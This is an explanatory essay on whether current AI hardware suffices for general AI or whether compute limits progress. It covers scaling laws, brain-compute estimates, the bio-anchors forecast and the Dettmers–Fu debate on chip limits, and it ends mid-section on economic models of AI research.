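# Whether existing hardware suffices for general AI or compute limits its progress

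## What the two claims say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although authors set the threshold differently. Companies trying to build it depend on specialised chips. They measure compute as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a task takes, and the rate in operations per second (FLOP/s). It has become common in the industry to claim that the hardware for AGI already exists, and also to claim that a shortage of compute is limiting AI progress.

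Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the first claim in a public question session on Reddit. The session took place on 31 October 2024, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024). A user asked, "Is AGI achievable with known hardware or will it take something entirely different?" Altman's whole reply, quoted in AIwire's *Sam Altman Says No GPT-5 This Year in Reddit AMA*, was "We believe it is achievable with current hardware."

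The second claim comes from Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google AI Studio. On 25 February 2026, he wrote on X, "The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated." He guessed that the gap between supply and demand was growing by a single-digit percentage every day, and called it "the rate limit on the impact AI will have in the economy/society". PC Gamer's *'The compute bottleneck is massively under appreciated' says Google AI Studio lead* (2026) reproduces the post.

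Altman was asked to choose between known hardware and something entirely different, so the natural reading of his answer is that AGI can be built with the kind of chips OpenAI already used. He didn't say how many chips it would take or how long they would have to run. In *Sam Altman Says AGI Is “Achievable With Current Hardware”*, Tangermann called the statement "fairly empty" because Altman never defined "current hardware". That criticism is fair to the answer alone, which Tangermann quotes without the question. Read with the question, the answer rules out little beyond the idea that AGI must wait for a new type of computer. Tangermann also recalls Elon Musk's old promise that the hardware in Tesla's cars would let them drive themselves, a promise Tesla has since removed from its website. Events could prove Musk wrong because each car carries one computer of fixed size. A claim about "current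 hardware" that gives no quantity is much harder to refute.

### Four meanings of "enough"

Whether a stock of chips is large enough depends on what it is used for. Four uses come up in this debate, and they need different kinds of compute.

| Enough hardware to… | Compute it takes | What sets the amount |
|---|---|---|
| **run** one general AI | Inference compute for one copy | Operations per second while the system works |
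| **train** one, once the method exists | Training compute for one model | Efficiency of the method; level of ability sought |
| **discover** the method | Experimental compute | Number and size of the trials researchers need |
| **serve** it to the whole economy | Inference compute for all users | Number of users; how much each one uses |

A developer uses training compute to produce one finished model, and experimental compute to try out ideas before and between final training runs. Inference compute is used to run a trained model, either for customers or for the developer's own research.

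Simple arithmetic connects the first two rows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated that a language model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) needs about 2N operations to process one token (a word or piece of a word). Training needs about 6N per token, because it also involves calculating how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and its training took about 87,000 petaflop-hours, or 3 × 10^23 FLOP, according to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026). A cluster would have to sustain about 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s to finish that training in ninety days. One copy of the trained model needs about 1.2 × 10^13 FLOP/s to write 35 tokens a second, so the cluster could run some 3,000 copies at once. That is an upper bound, since moving data in and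 out of memory often slows a running model more than the arithmetic does. Even so, the model's size cancels out of the ratio, and hardware that can train a model in a few months is far more than enough to run one copy of it.

Nothing similar holds for the other two rows. Discovery can require many training runs, most of which produce nothing useful. The compute needed for serving depends on demand. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* notes that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times the compute.

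Kilpatrick's post belongs in the last row, since he wrote about the impact of AI on the economy and society. His figure was a guess. He seems right that the gap is growing, but his rate, read literally, is too high. If the "gap" means the ratio of demand to supply, growth of even 1% a day compounds to a factor of about 38 in a year. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), a more careful attempt by the research group Epoch AI three months later, estimates that the world's inference capacity grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and demand for tokens by a factor of roughly 10, with heavy caveats about the demand figure. At those rates, the ratio grows about threefold a year, or 0.3% a day.

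The uses also compete for the same chips. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, Dwarkesh Patel cites an Epoch estimate that about a quarter of OpenAI's 2024 spending on compute went to inference, and guesses that the share is now half or more. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reports that OpenAI closed its video generator Sora to free compute for other work. A shortage caused by customer demand can therefore leave researchers with less compute, even if their own needs haven't changed.

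### Possibility and pace

The claim that existing hardware suffices means that some possible program would be an AGI if run on that hardware. This could be true today even if nobody finds the program for fifty years. It could also be true without anyone having grounds to believe it, since the only conclusive proof would be the program itself.

If compute is the bottleneck, one more unit of it would speed up progress more than spending the same amount on anything else. Engineers use a stricter version of this claim for supply chains. A Stanford course page describes AI compute as a chain of chips, memory, energy and networking, in which usable compute grows only as fast as the most limiting component allows. Both versions concern the effect of the next unit and set no threshold, so someone can hold either without an opinion on how much compute AGI would take.

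Suppose, with invented numbers, that the right method would train an AGI with 10^26 FLOP, and that a company already has the hardware for a run that size. Finding the method takes a thousand experiments of 10^25 FLOP each, or 10^28 in total, and the company can spare 10^27 a year for experiments. The search would then take ten years, or five with twice the experimental compute. Throughout the search, the company's hardware is sufficient in the sense of the table's second row, but compute is still the bottleneck in the sense of the third.

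Altman made both claims in the same Reddit session. AIwire reports that he attributed slow releases partly to "a lot of limitations and hard decisions" about how OpenAI divided its compute among many good ideas. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, gave the need to "scale compute" as one reason for Sora's delay, according to Martin's *redditで開催されたOpenAIのAMAの回答まとめ*, a Japanese compilation that keeps the English originals. These answers don't contradict Altman's first answer, because that one is about what existing hardware can do and these are about what a company must postpone when it has too little of it.

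Some readings do collide, though:

- Someone who thinks the existing stock could *serve* AGI to everyone who wants it disagrees with Kilpatrick outright.
- Someone who thinks that present budgets would *train* an AGI with present methods disagrees with anyone who thinks those methods will get there only through much larger runs.
- Someone who thinks that *discovery* waits purely on ideas, so that a laboratory with twice the chips would be no faster, disagrees with anyone who sees experimental compute as the limit on research.

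The last of these disputes is the hardest to settle by looking at hardware, because it depends on whether researchers can make up for missing compute by thinking harder. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls compute bottlenecks the best objection to the idea that AI could speed up its own progress through software alone, but argues that thought replaces compute more easily in AI research than economic estimates from other fields suggest.

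### The basic scaling law

Both claims can be stated more exactly with a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. The error in question is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token of text it has not seen. The simplest version is

loss = floor + k × C^(−a)

where C is training compute and k and a are constants fitted to experiments. The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets it as the unpredictability of the text itself: several words could reasonably come next, and no model can know which one the writer chose. The rest, k × C^(−a), is the reducible loss. It is the only part that compute can buy down.

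If a = 0.05, for example, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which is a reduction of about 11%. A hundred times the compute reduces it by about 21%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times as much. The reducible loss keeps falling as compute grows, but each further reduction of the same proportion requires multiplying an ever larger amount of compute by the same factor.

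Kaplan and colleagues found the value 0.05 over more than seven orders of magnitude of compute. They fitted the whole loss without a floor, though they noted that performance must flatten out before the loss reaches zero. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) show in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that omitting the floor can shrink the fitted exponent by more than half. They included a floor when they refitted data from Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how best to use a training budget, and got an exponent of 0.16 or 0.178, depending on the method. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys earlier work and finds that nearly every study got an exponent close to 0.05 without a floor. One set of results in that paper gives 0.067 without a floor and 0.12 with one, and the fit with a floor is much closer.

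| Exponent a | Fit | Cut from 10× compute | Compute needed to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Kaplan and colleagues, no floor | 11% | about 1,000,000× |
| 0.12 | *Logarithmic-time Schedules*, with floor | 24% | about 320× |
| 0.16 | Barkeshli and colleagues, with floor | 31% | about 76× |
| 0.178 | Barkeshli and colleagues, with floor | 34% | about 49× |

The last two columns are calculated from the exponents. The gain in the first row is closer to the others than the percentages suggest, because without a floor the 11% applies to the entire loss, while the larger percentages in the other rows apply only to the part above the floor. For a model with a loss of 2.6 and a floor of 1.8, the predicted reduction in loss from ten times the compute is 0.28 in the first row and 0.25 in the third. For a better model, with a loss of 2.0, the predictions are 0.22 and 0.06. The fits agree where the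 data are plentiful and diverge near the floor, which is where forecasters want to use them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the law as a local empirical model and warns against taking it for a universal theorem.

The formula predicts loss, which measures how well a model guesses text, but a company wants to know which tasks the model can do. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) partly connects the two by fitting the same form, a floor plus a power of compute, to the negative logarithm of the rate at which models solve benchmark problems. The exponent rises from 0.12 to 0.375 as models are allowed more attempts per problem. Extra attempts use inference compute, so what a developer gains from more training depends partly on how much compute it will use to run the model afterwards.

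### Effective compute

The discussion so far assumes a fixed method, but researchers keep finding ways to reach the same loss with less compute. Effective compute is the usual way to put increases in compute and improvements in method on one scale. It is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen reference date. A method that needs a tenth of the compute for the same result counts as a tenfold gain, so a run of 10^25 FLOP with that method has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP. Effective compute replaces C in the formula. On a graph of loss against actual compute, the better method shifts the whole curve to the left.

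Dividing the same compute differently between model size and data can produce a better model without new hardware. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. With ten times the compute, they would use about 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the data. In Barkeshli and colleagues' analysis of the Chinchilla data, it is better to increase both by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. This division produces a better model with the same chips and at the same cost. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) assumes the Chinchilla formula is correct and calculates how much compute the newer division saves.

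The saving depends on how much compute the developer has, which is a weakness of expressing effective compute as a single number. An improvement can multiply effective compute by one factor in a small experiment and by another in a large run, and a total that multiplies many such gains together includes the error in each. Some improvements might change the slope of the curve as well as its position. Barkeshli and colleagues report preliminary signs of this in models of two and four layers, where a different way of setting up the network raised the exponent for model size from about 0.35 to about 0.5. They leave open whether this holds in models of commercial size. The gain from a steeper slope would grow with compute, so a fixed multiplier can't represent it.

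### What the claims imply for curves and dates

If some level of loss corresponded to AGI, the formula would give the compute needed to reach it, and the sufficiency claim would depend on whether that amount fit within a budget. "Achievable with current hardware" would be true in two cases. The present curve might reach the required level within present budgets, leaving mostly engineering and money as the remaining work. Or the present curve might fall short, but a better method might shift it enough to reach that level within the same budgets. Another Reddit user raised this distinction, asking whether known neural-network designs would be enough or whether AGI needed new fundamental breakthroughs. Mark Chen, OpenAI's senior vice president of research, replied, "Does it count if the architecture breakthrough is proposed by an existing LLM?" An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system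 OpenAI already had. That is his entire reply in Martin's compilation, and it allows for the second case.

A third possibility is that the required loss lies below the floor. In that case, no amount of compute would be enough without a change in what the model learns from or what it learns to do. The fits above don't include a loss at which a model becomes an AGI, so they can't determine which case holds.

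The size of the budget is also uncertain, because "current hardware" can mean everything that exists or only what one company can put into one run, and the first is much larger. Epoch's estimate of inference capacity counts 48,000 racks of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power. At their highest advertised speed, in very coarse 4-bit arithmetic, these chips together perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP/s. In 55 days they would perform 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 640,000 times what GPT-3 took and the size of run that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* considered likely to be feasible by the end of the decade. Real training would take several times longer, because it uses slower, more precise arithmetic and never reaches the advertised speed. The chips also belong to many owners in many places.

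For training, the bottleneck claim implies that the curve is still falling at present budgets, steeply enough for the next multiple of compute to be worth its price. The claim implies nothing about the curve when applied to serving, because demand for a model could exceed the supply of compute even if the model never improved.

The two claims also lead to different forecasts. If AGI requires only more training compute, its date depends on how fast hardware and efficiency improve, and anyone can calculate it from a few assumptions. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute. Patel estimates that a laboratory's compute grows about threefold a year, so reaching that level would take 6.3 years, or 3.1 years if efficiency also triples every year. Anything that slows construction would delay that date. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a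 lead time of almost zero for a developer that rents a few chips, two to three years for a very large data centre with its own power plant, and four to five years for a new chip factory. Developers that already spend more therefore wait longer for their next increase in compute.

If general AI depends on a missing idea, hardware growth is a much weaker guide to when it will arrive. A forecaster might give the idea a 10% chance of arriving in any year. That implies even odds of its arriving within six to seven years, but also about a one-in-eight chance that it still hasn't come after twenty. More chips would change those odds only by letting researchers run more experiments. But the longer the idea takes, the more hardware will have accumulated by the time it arrives, and a developer could then use the new method at great scale almost at once. Researchers call this accumulated hardware a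 hardware overhang.

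## Estimates from the brain and from physics

No scaling law specifies how much compute an AGI would need, but the human brain is a working general intelligence that can be measured, and it runs on about 20 watts. Estimating how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the brain's work would help quantify the claim that current hardware suffices. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) estimates the rate of arithmetic that would be enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people.

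### Three ways to estimate the brain's rate

Neurons signal to each other with electrical pulses, or spikes, which cross junctions called synapses. Carlsmith's main method adds up the arithmetic needed to imitate this signalling. The brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and an average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses each second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each arrival gives a total of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The number of FLOP per arrival is the most contentious factor. One or two are enough if only the strength of the synapse matters, but a hundred may be too few if the chemistry inside the cell contributes much to the computation. Carlsmith found arguments on both sides and thought the ones for lower numbers were stronger.

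Another method starts from a part of the brain that programs can already imitate and scales up. In the 1990s the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with about 10^9 operations a second. He assumed the brain was about 75,000 times larger, which gives about 10^14 operations a second for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this kind of estimate less weight, because the retina may not be typical of the brain and nobody is sure what the visual cortex computes. Some newer models of retinal neurons lead to much higher numbers. Carlsmith treats the visual-cortex estimates as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

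The third method uses physics to set an upper limit. Landauer's principle, a result in thermodynamics, gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every operation a computer would need to imitate it, that number is also a ceiling on the FLOP/s the computer would need. This condition is an assumption about how brains work and doesn't follow from thermodynamics. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed its bounds.

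Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10^21. These are degrees of belief, and 10^15 isn't a measured speed of the brain. The real minimum could be far lower, because it is easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that less wouldn't be. But Carlsmith isn't a neuroscientist, and he suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low figures.

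### A brain beside a chip

In 2020 Carlsmith compared his range with Nvidia's V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s. A current equivalent is the B300, which by January 2026 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia rates it at about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, with 288 gigabytes of memory readable at 8 terabytes a second. The table compares these ratings with the requirements of a model that stores one byte per synapse and reads that byte whenever a spike arrives.

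| | Brain-scale model | One B300 | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^15 FLOP/s (10^13 to 10^17) | 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s | fewer than 1 (at most 40) |
| Memory | 100 to 1,000 terabytes | 0.288 terabytes | about 350 to 3,500 |
| Memory bandwidth | 10 to 1,000 terabytes a second | 8 terabytes a second | about 1 to 125 |

Less than half of one chip supplies the arithmetic on Carlsmith's central estimate, but just holding the synapses would take hundreds or thousands of chips. Carlsmith warns that his FLOP/s figures assume memory and bandwidth don't limit the computation. He gives the example of the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose brain simulation had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connections.

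But an AI doesn't have to copy the brain synapse by synapse. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and fits on three B300s at one byte per parameter. It is unknown whether a general AI could be that compact. The table supports the first sense of "enough hardware", running one AI, as far as arithmetic goes, but it doesn't settle whether one copy would take one chip or a thousand.

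### A lifetime of learning

The same figure gives a rough estimate of the compute needed for training. A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, and 10^15 FLOP/s over that time comes to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI's largest published estimate for a training run is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. That is about 500 times the lifetime total. Grok 4's training used more compute than a lifetime would at any rate in Carlsmith's main range. At the top of that range, 10^17 FLOP/s, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. The two are equal at about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, and at his outer bound of 10^21 FLOP/s a lifetime would take 2,000 times as much compute as Grok 4's training did.

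So if someone had a learning method as economical as the brain's, and it ran well on chips, a company could probably train a general AI with hardware it already owns. That conditional is the strongest support the brain gives to Altman's claim. It doesn't show that anyone has such a method or is close to one. If anything, Grok 4 is evidence that present methods are much less economical, because 500 lifetimes of arithmetic didn't produce a system that matches people across most cognitive work. (The other explanation is that 10^15 is too low.)

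The lifetime budget also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a newborn's brain. The 10^24 FLOP cover only what the child learns after birth, so in the terms of the earlier table, the figure is an estimate for *training* that excludes *discovery*.

### From anchors to dates

Ajeya Cotra, another researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned numbers like these into a forecast. The foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, as Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* recounts. Her report, also from 2020, made several guesses at the training compute required, each anchored to a fact of biology:

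- The **lifetime** anchor is the calculation above, about 10^24 FLOP before adjustments.
- The **evolution** anchor counts the computation in the nervous systems of all the animals that lived between the first neurons and modern humans. Cotra put it at about 10^41 FLOP.
- The **neural network** anchors assume a model that runs at about the brain's rate and use scaling laws to estimate how many examples it must learn from.
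- The **genome** anchor is similar, but takes the model's number of parameters from the amount of information in human DNA.

The neural network anchors depend heavily on how long one example lasts. Cotra called this length the horizon, meaning how long the model has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. To illustrate with round numbers, a model that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s and needs 10^14 examples takes 10^29 FLOP to train if each example lasts a second, about 10^34 if each lasts a day, and about 3 × 10^36 if each lasts a year. Cotra couldn't know which horizon general intelligence requires, so she used short, medium and long ones and took a weighted average over all the anchors.

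To get dates, she projected the effective compute of the largest affordable training run in each future year, based on the price of computing, how much companies would spend and algorithmic efficiency. The forecast year is when this projection reaches the requirement. Her median was in the early 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the error mainly to one input. It draws on John Crox's 2025 review of Tom Davidson's updated version of the model. Crox replaced the growth rates Cotra and Davidson had assumed with ones Epoch AI had since measured or projected.

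| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in the largest run | about 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |
| Years to grow by a factor of 10^12 | 22 | 12 |

The first 2.8 and the years in the last row can be calculated from the other numbers in their columns. Alexander describes the gap between GPT-3 and the target as about twelve orders of magnitude. At a constant growth rate from 2020, that gap would close by 2042 in one column and 2032 in the other. Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because she expected growth in spending to slow. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for about three quarters of the difference between the columns on a logarithmic scale, which is the scale that matters for dates.

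Cotra said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. By 2019 the requirement had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, so efficiency had improved by about 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered the rate to 1.3× because she expected slower progress on a general AI than on a narrow benchmark that many researchers could optimise directly. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where many improvements remain to be found, than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Even the unadjusted 1.7× would therefore have been too low.

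Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, had argued early on that the forecast was little more than an elaborate way of assuming that chips would keep getting cheaper. Chip prices were the wrong input to pick, but the general complaint was sound, since one weakly supported growth rate moved the answer by a decade or more. Marius Hobbhahn, now of the evaluation group Apollo Research, pointed out more exactly that Cotra had entered the rates as single values instead of ranges, which made the final distribution of dates too narrow. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast.

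Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole method because he thought the compute used by brains and evolution had no known connection to the compute a machine would need, and that a new paradigm would make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* sides with him. It points out that more than 90% of the evolution anchor's computation took place in nematodes, tiny worms whose numbers have no obvious bearing on how human intelligence evolved. Alexander replies that the extreme anchors cancel out and that dropping them hardly changes the date. He is right about the arithmetic, but this doesn't answer the complaint that a procedure that produced the nematode figure might also have produced bad numbers in the middle of the range.

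The two also disagree about whether the new paradigm has already come. Since 2024, developers have improved results by letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Alexander calls this a kink too small to matter across twelve orders of magnitude. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence* counts it as the kind of change Yudkowsky predicted, and notes that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier numbered model used about a hundred times as much as the one before. The disagreement is partly about how to classify improvements. Because effective compute is defined by results, anything that makes a model better for the same training compute can be counted as algorithmic efficiency, and almost no discovery could count against the framework. The framework is therefore convenient for describing the past but less informative about future surprises.

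It is premature to treat Cotra's forecast as refuted, as both retrospectives do. Nobody has yet built an AI that is generally agreed to be an AGI, so they compare her 2020 forecast with newer forecasts. The record does refute her growth rate for effective compute. But of her estimates of how much compute an AGI takes, only the lowest has been tested. Several training runs have passed the 10^24 FLOP of a human lifetime without producing an AGI.

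### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of chips

Cotra's method assumes that usable compute keeps growing. In December 2025 Tim Dettmers, a specialist in running AI models efficiently, denied this in an essay called *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. His argument runs as follows:

1. Useful computing requires moving data as well as doing arithmetic. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper, but the cost of moving data rises with the square of the distance, so memory becomes relatively more expensive. A maker could put 10^19 FLOP/s on one chip and have no way to supply it with data.
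2. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is already close to the physical optimum for combining local arithmetic with distant information.
3. Steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources.
4. Chips used to supply that growth, but their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Gains since then came from features that designers can add only once, such as faster memory and coarser number formats, and the list is nearly used up.
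5. Better engineering of whole racks of chips can still help, but will run out in 2026 or 2027.
6. Scaling therefore now costs exponentially more money for each step, and has "maybe one, maybe two more years" left.

He adds that a true AGI would have to do physical work, for which training data are too expensive to collect. This argument matters only if AGI is defined to include robotics, and in this debate the definition usually covers only cognitive work.

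Dan Fu answered a week later with an essay whose two main replies are summarized in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025). First, developers use only about 20% of their chips' rated arithmetic in leading training runs, and often less than 10% when they run finished models. Second, today's models are "a lagging indicator" because developers trained them on older chips, before clusters of 100,000 or more of the latest ones came into use. On this view, better software and coarser number formats would yield another factor of ten.

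Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice-president at Together AI, which rents out chips and sells access to models running on them. Together AI would lose business if customers came to believe that more computing had stopped being useful. Dettmers, who works at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, has a milder interest in the opposite view, since his research is about getting good results from few chips. The two debated their essays in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed to some extent that practical usefulness is the thing to watch.

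#### Idle arithmetic

Fu's 20% is about right for training. In a post, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, quotes Meta's announcement that it achieved 390 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip while training Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 chips in 8-bit arithmetic. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 1,980 × 10^12 FLOP/s in that format, so Meta got about 20% of the rated speed. DeepSeek's published figures for V3 (37 billion parameters active at a time, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours) imply about 17%, assuming 6 operations per parameter per token.

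But the first premise of Dettmers's argument may explain why the chips' arithmetic units sit idle. Suppose a B300 runs DeepSeek-V3 for a single user, ignoring that the model needs three chips to hold it. The chip must read 37 gigabytes of parameters from memory for each token, so at 8 terabytes a second it can produce about 216 tokens a second. Each token takes about 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP, so the chip performs 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s, or 0.3% of its 8-bit rating. It spends nearly all its time waiting for data. The dispute is over how much of that waiting engineers can remove.

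Handling requests from many users together reduces the time a chip spends reading parameters from memory, because one reading serves many tokens. Dettmers accepts this and says that software could bring the same efficiency to providers with few users. DeepSeek went further and designed its model around the hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company worked within the limits of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, including their memory capacity and the connections between them. The chip analyst Dylan Patel claims, in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one.

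Better utilisation can speed up training by less than a factor of five, since going from 20% to 100% would be a fivefold gain and nobody reaches 100%. Fu's factor of ten thus needs something more, such as training in 4-bit arithmetic, for which the B300's rating is about three times its 8-bit one. A fivefold gain would be useful, but the industry gets the same from about 21 months of buying chips at the recent pace, and it can make the gain from utilisation only once. Fu's figures show that the limit is further away than Dettmers says, but they don't rule out a limit.

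#### Whether chips have stopped improving

Carlsmith's V100 can be used to check the fourth premise. It came out in 2017 with 16-bit arithmetic, fast stacked memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, so it already had several of the features on Dettmers's list. The B300 is about 20 times as fast in the same 16-bit format. Even at an assumed $50,000 a chip, it delivers four or five times as much arithmetic per dollar as the V100. Performance per dollar therefore did not peak in 2018, but it grew by only about 20% a year.

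Memory bandwidth rose about ninefold between the same two chips, less than half as much as arithmetic speed, which fits the first premise. The most recent step also seems to match what Dettmers would expect. SemiAnalysis, Patel's research firm, reports that the B300 does over 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than its predecessor, the B200, but is roughly as fast at 16-bit arithmetic.

The limits Dettmers describes are limits of current chipmaking. A B300 draws about 1,400 watts, so each 16-bit operation uses some 200 million times the Landauer minimum energy for erasing a bit. If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, the brain does nearly 30 times as much computation per joule as the chip. The brain runs on 20 watts, so general intelligence is physically possible at that power. Dettmers's argument is most persuasive as a claim that chip makers have no affordable way to reach similar efficiency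 within the next few years.

#### What 2026 brought

Dettmers's forecast, counted from the date of his essay, has scaling ending between December 2026 and December 2027. There is no sign in the hardware data of an end by the earlier date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which collects the group's data up to November 2026, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but twice as much computing power, because the newer chips were more powerful.

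Epoch AI also found that global capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold over one year. The world's capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on memory and the links between chips, grew 4.6-fold over the same year. Each unit of arithmetic therefore became about 1.8 times as useful for running agents, so hardware makers are improving the parts that Dettmers identifies as the obstacle. But he did allow for such gains until 2026 or 2027, and one year of data isn't enough to distinguish a lasting trend from the last of the easy improvements.

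The models also did not level off after Google's Gemini release in late 2025, though he had suggested they might. Astral Codex Ten found in 2026 that the scaling laws had mostly held and that the tasks AI systems could complete were approaching a day of human work. Both better training methods and more compute contributed to this, so it is weaker evidence about scaling than about progress in general. The one-year version of the forecast looks wrong, and the two-year version is still open. His point about cost has held up better. Value per chip improves by 20% a year, which accounts for only a small part of the growth in computing power. Most of the growth comes from buying more chips, which can continue only while there is enough money, electricity and factory capacity.

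### How many copies the installed chips could run

If the missing method is found and needs no more than the brain's rate of arithmetic, the number of copies that could run at once depends on the size of the hardware overhang, which is easy to estimate within wide limits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's total AI computing power at that of more than 15 million H100 chips, in data from January 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so one chip matches Carlsmith's central estimate and a hundred match the top of his main range.

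Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind at between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

| Chips per copy | Rate per copy | Copies on the world's stock | Copies at Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^15 FLOP/s | 15 million | 1 to 2.5 million |
| 100 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 150,000 | 10,000 to 25,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^21 FLOP/s | 15 | 1 or 2 |

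If the stock has grown since January at the 2.6-fold annual rate, it had passed 30 million by November 2026, and the numbers for the world roughly double. These numbers are for chips running at their full rating, and at 20% utilisation they fall to a fifth. A copy that worked around the clock at human speed would work as many hours as four full-time workers.

Today's models need much less than one chip per copy. An H100 running DeepSeek-V3 at 5% of the chip's 16-bit rating can write about 680 tokens a second, enough for about 19 copies at 35 tokens a second each. At that rate, the January stock could run nearly 300 million copies, although the memory each copy needs for a long task would lower the figure. The size of the overhang depends far more on which of these models a general AI would resemble than on the exact number of chips.

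The overhang would also take time to use. Most of the chips are busy with work that customers pay for, so the first developer with the new method could use its own share immediately but would have to rent or buy the rest. If developers reach general AI by gradually enlarging their training runs rather than through a sudden discovery, each improved model runs on the chips that ran the last one, and no large stock suddenly becomes useful.

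Dettmers warns that if better methods bring more progress than scale does, the owners' hardware "becomes a liability and not an asset", because small competitors could match the leaders without it. That would be true if demand for AI stayed the same while each model needed fewer chips. But with a general AI, the owner of a million chips could run a million workers while a small competitor could run a few hundred, and the less compute each copy needed, the more copies those chips could run.

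## Economic models of AI research

A developer that could run a million copies of a general AI could put many of them to work on AI research. Any better algorithms they found would let the same chips run more copies, or more capable ones, and these could find further improvements. Software-only acceleration is AI progress that speeds itself up this way on a fixed stock of hardware. If it is possible, existing hardware could support much more capable AI than it does with present methods, and compute would matter less to the pace of research. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a million extra researchers with no extra compute might spend most of their time waiting for results.

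Economists have long studied whether a shortage of machines limits what extra workers can produce in a factory. The answer depends on how easily workers can replace machines, and several recent papers examine how easily labor can replace compute in AI research.

### The ideas equation

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, adapt an equation that growth economists use for the rate at which ideas accumulate:

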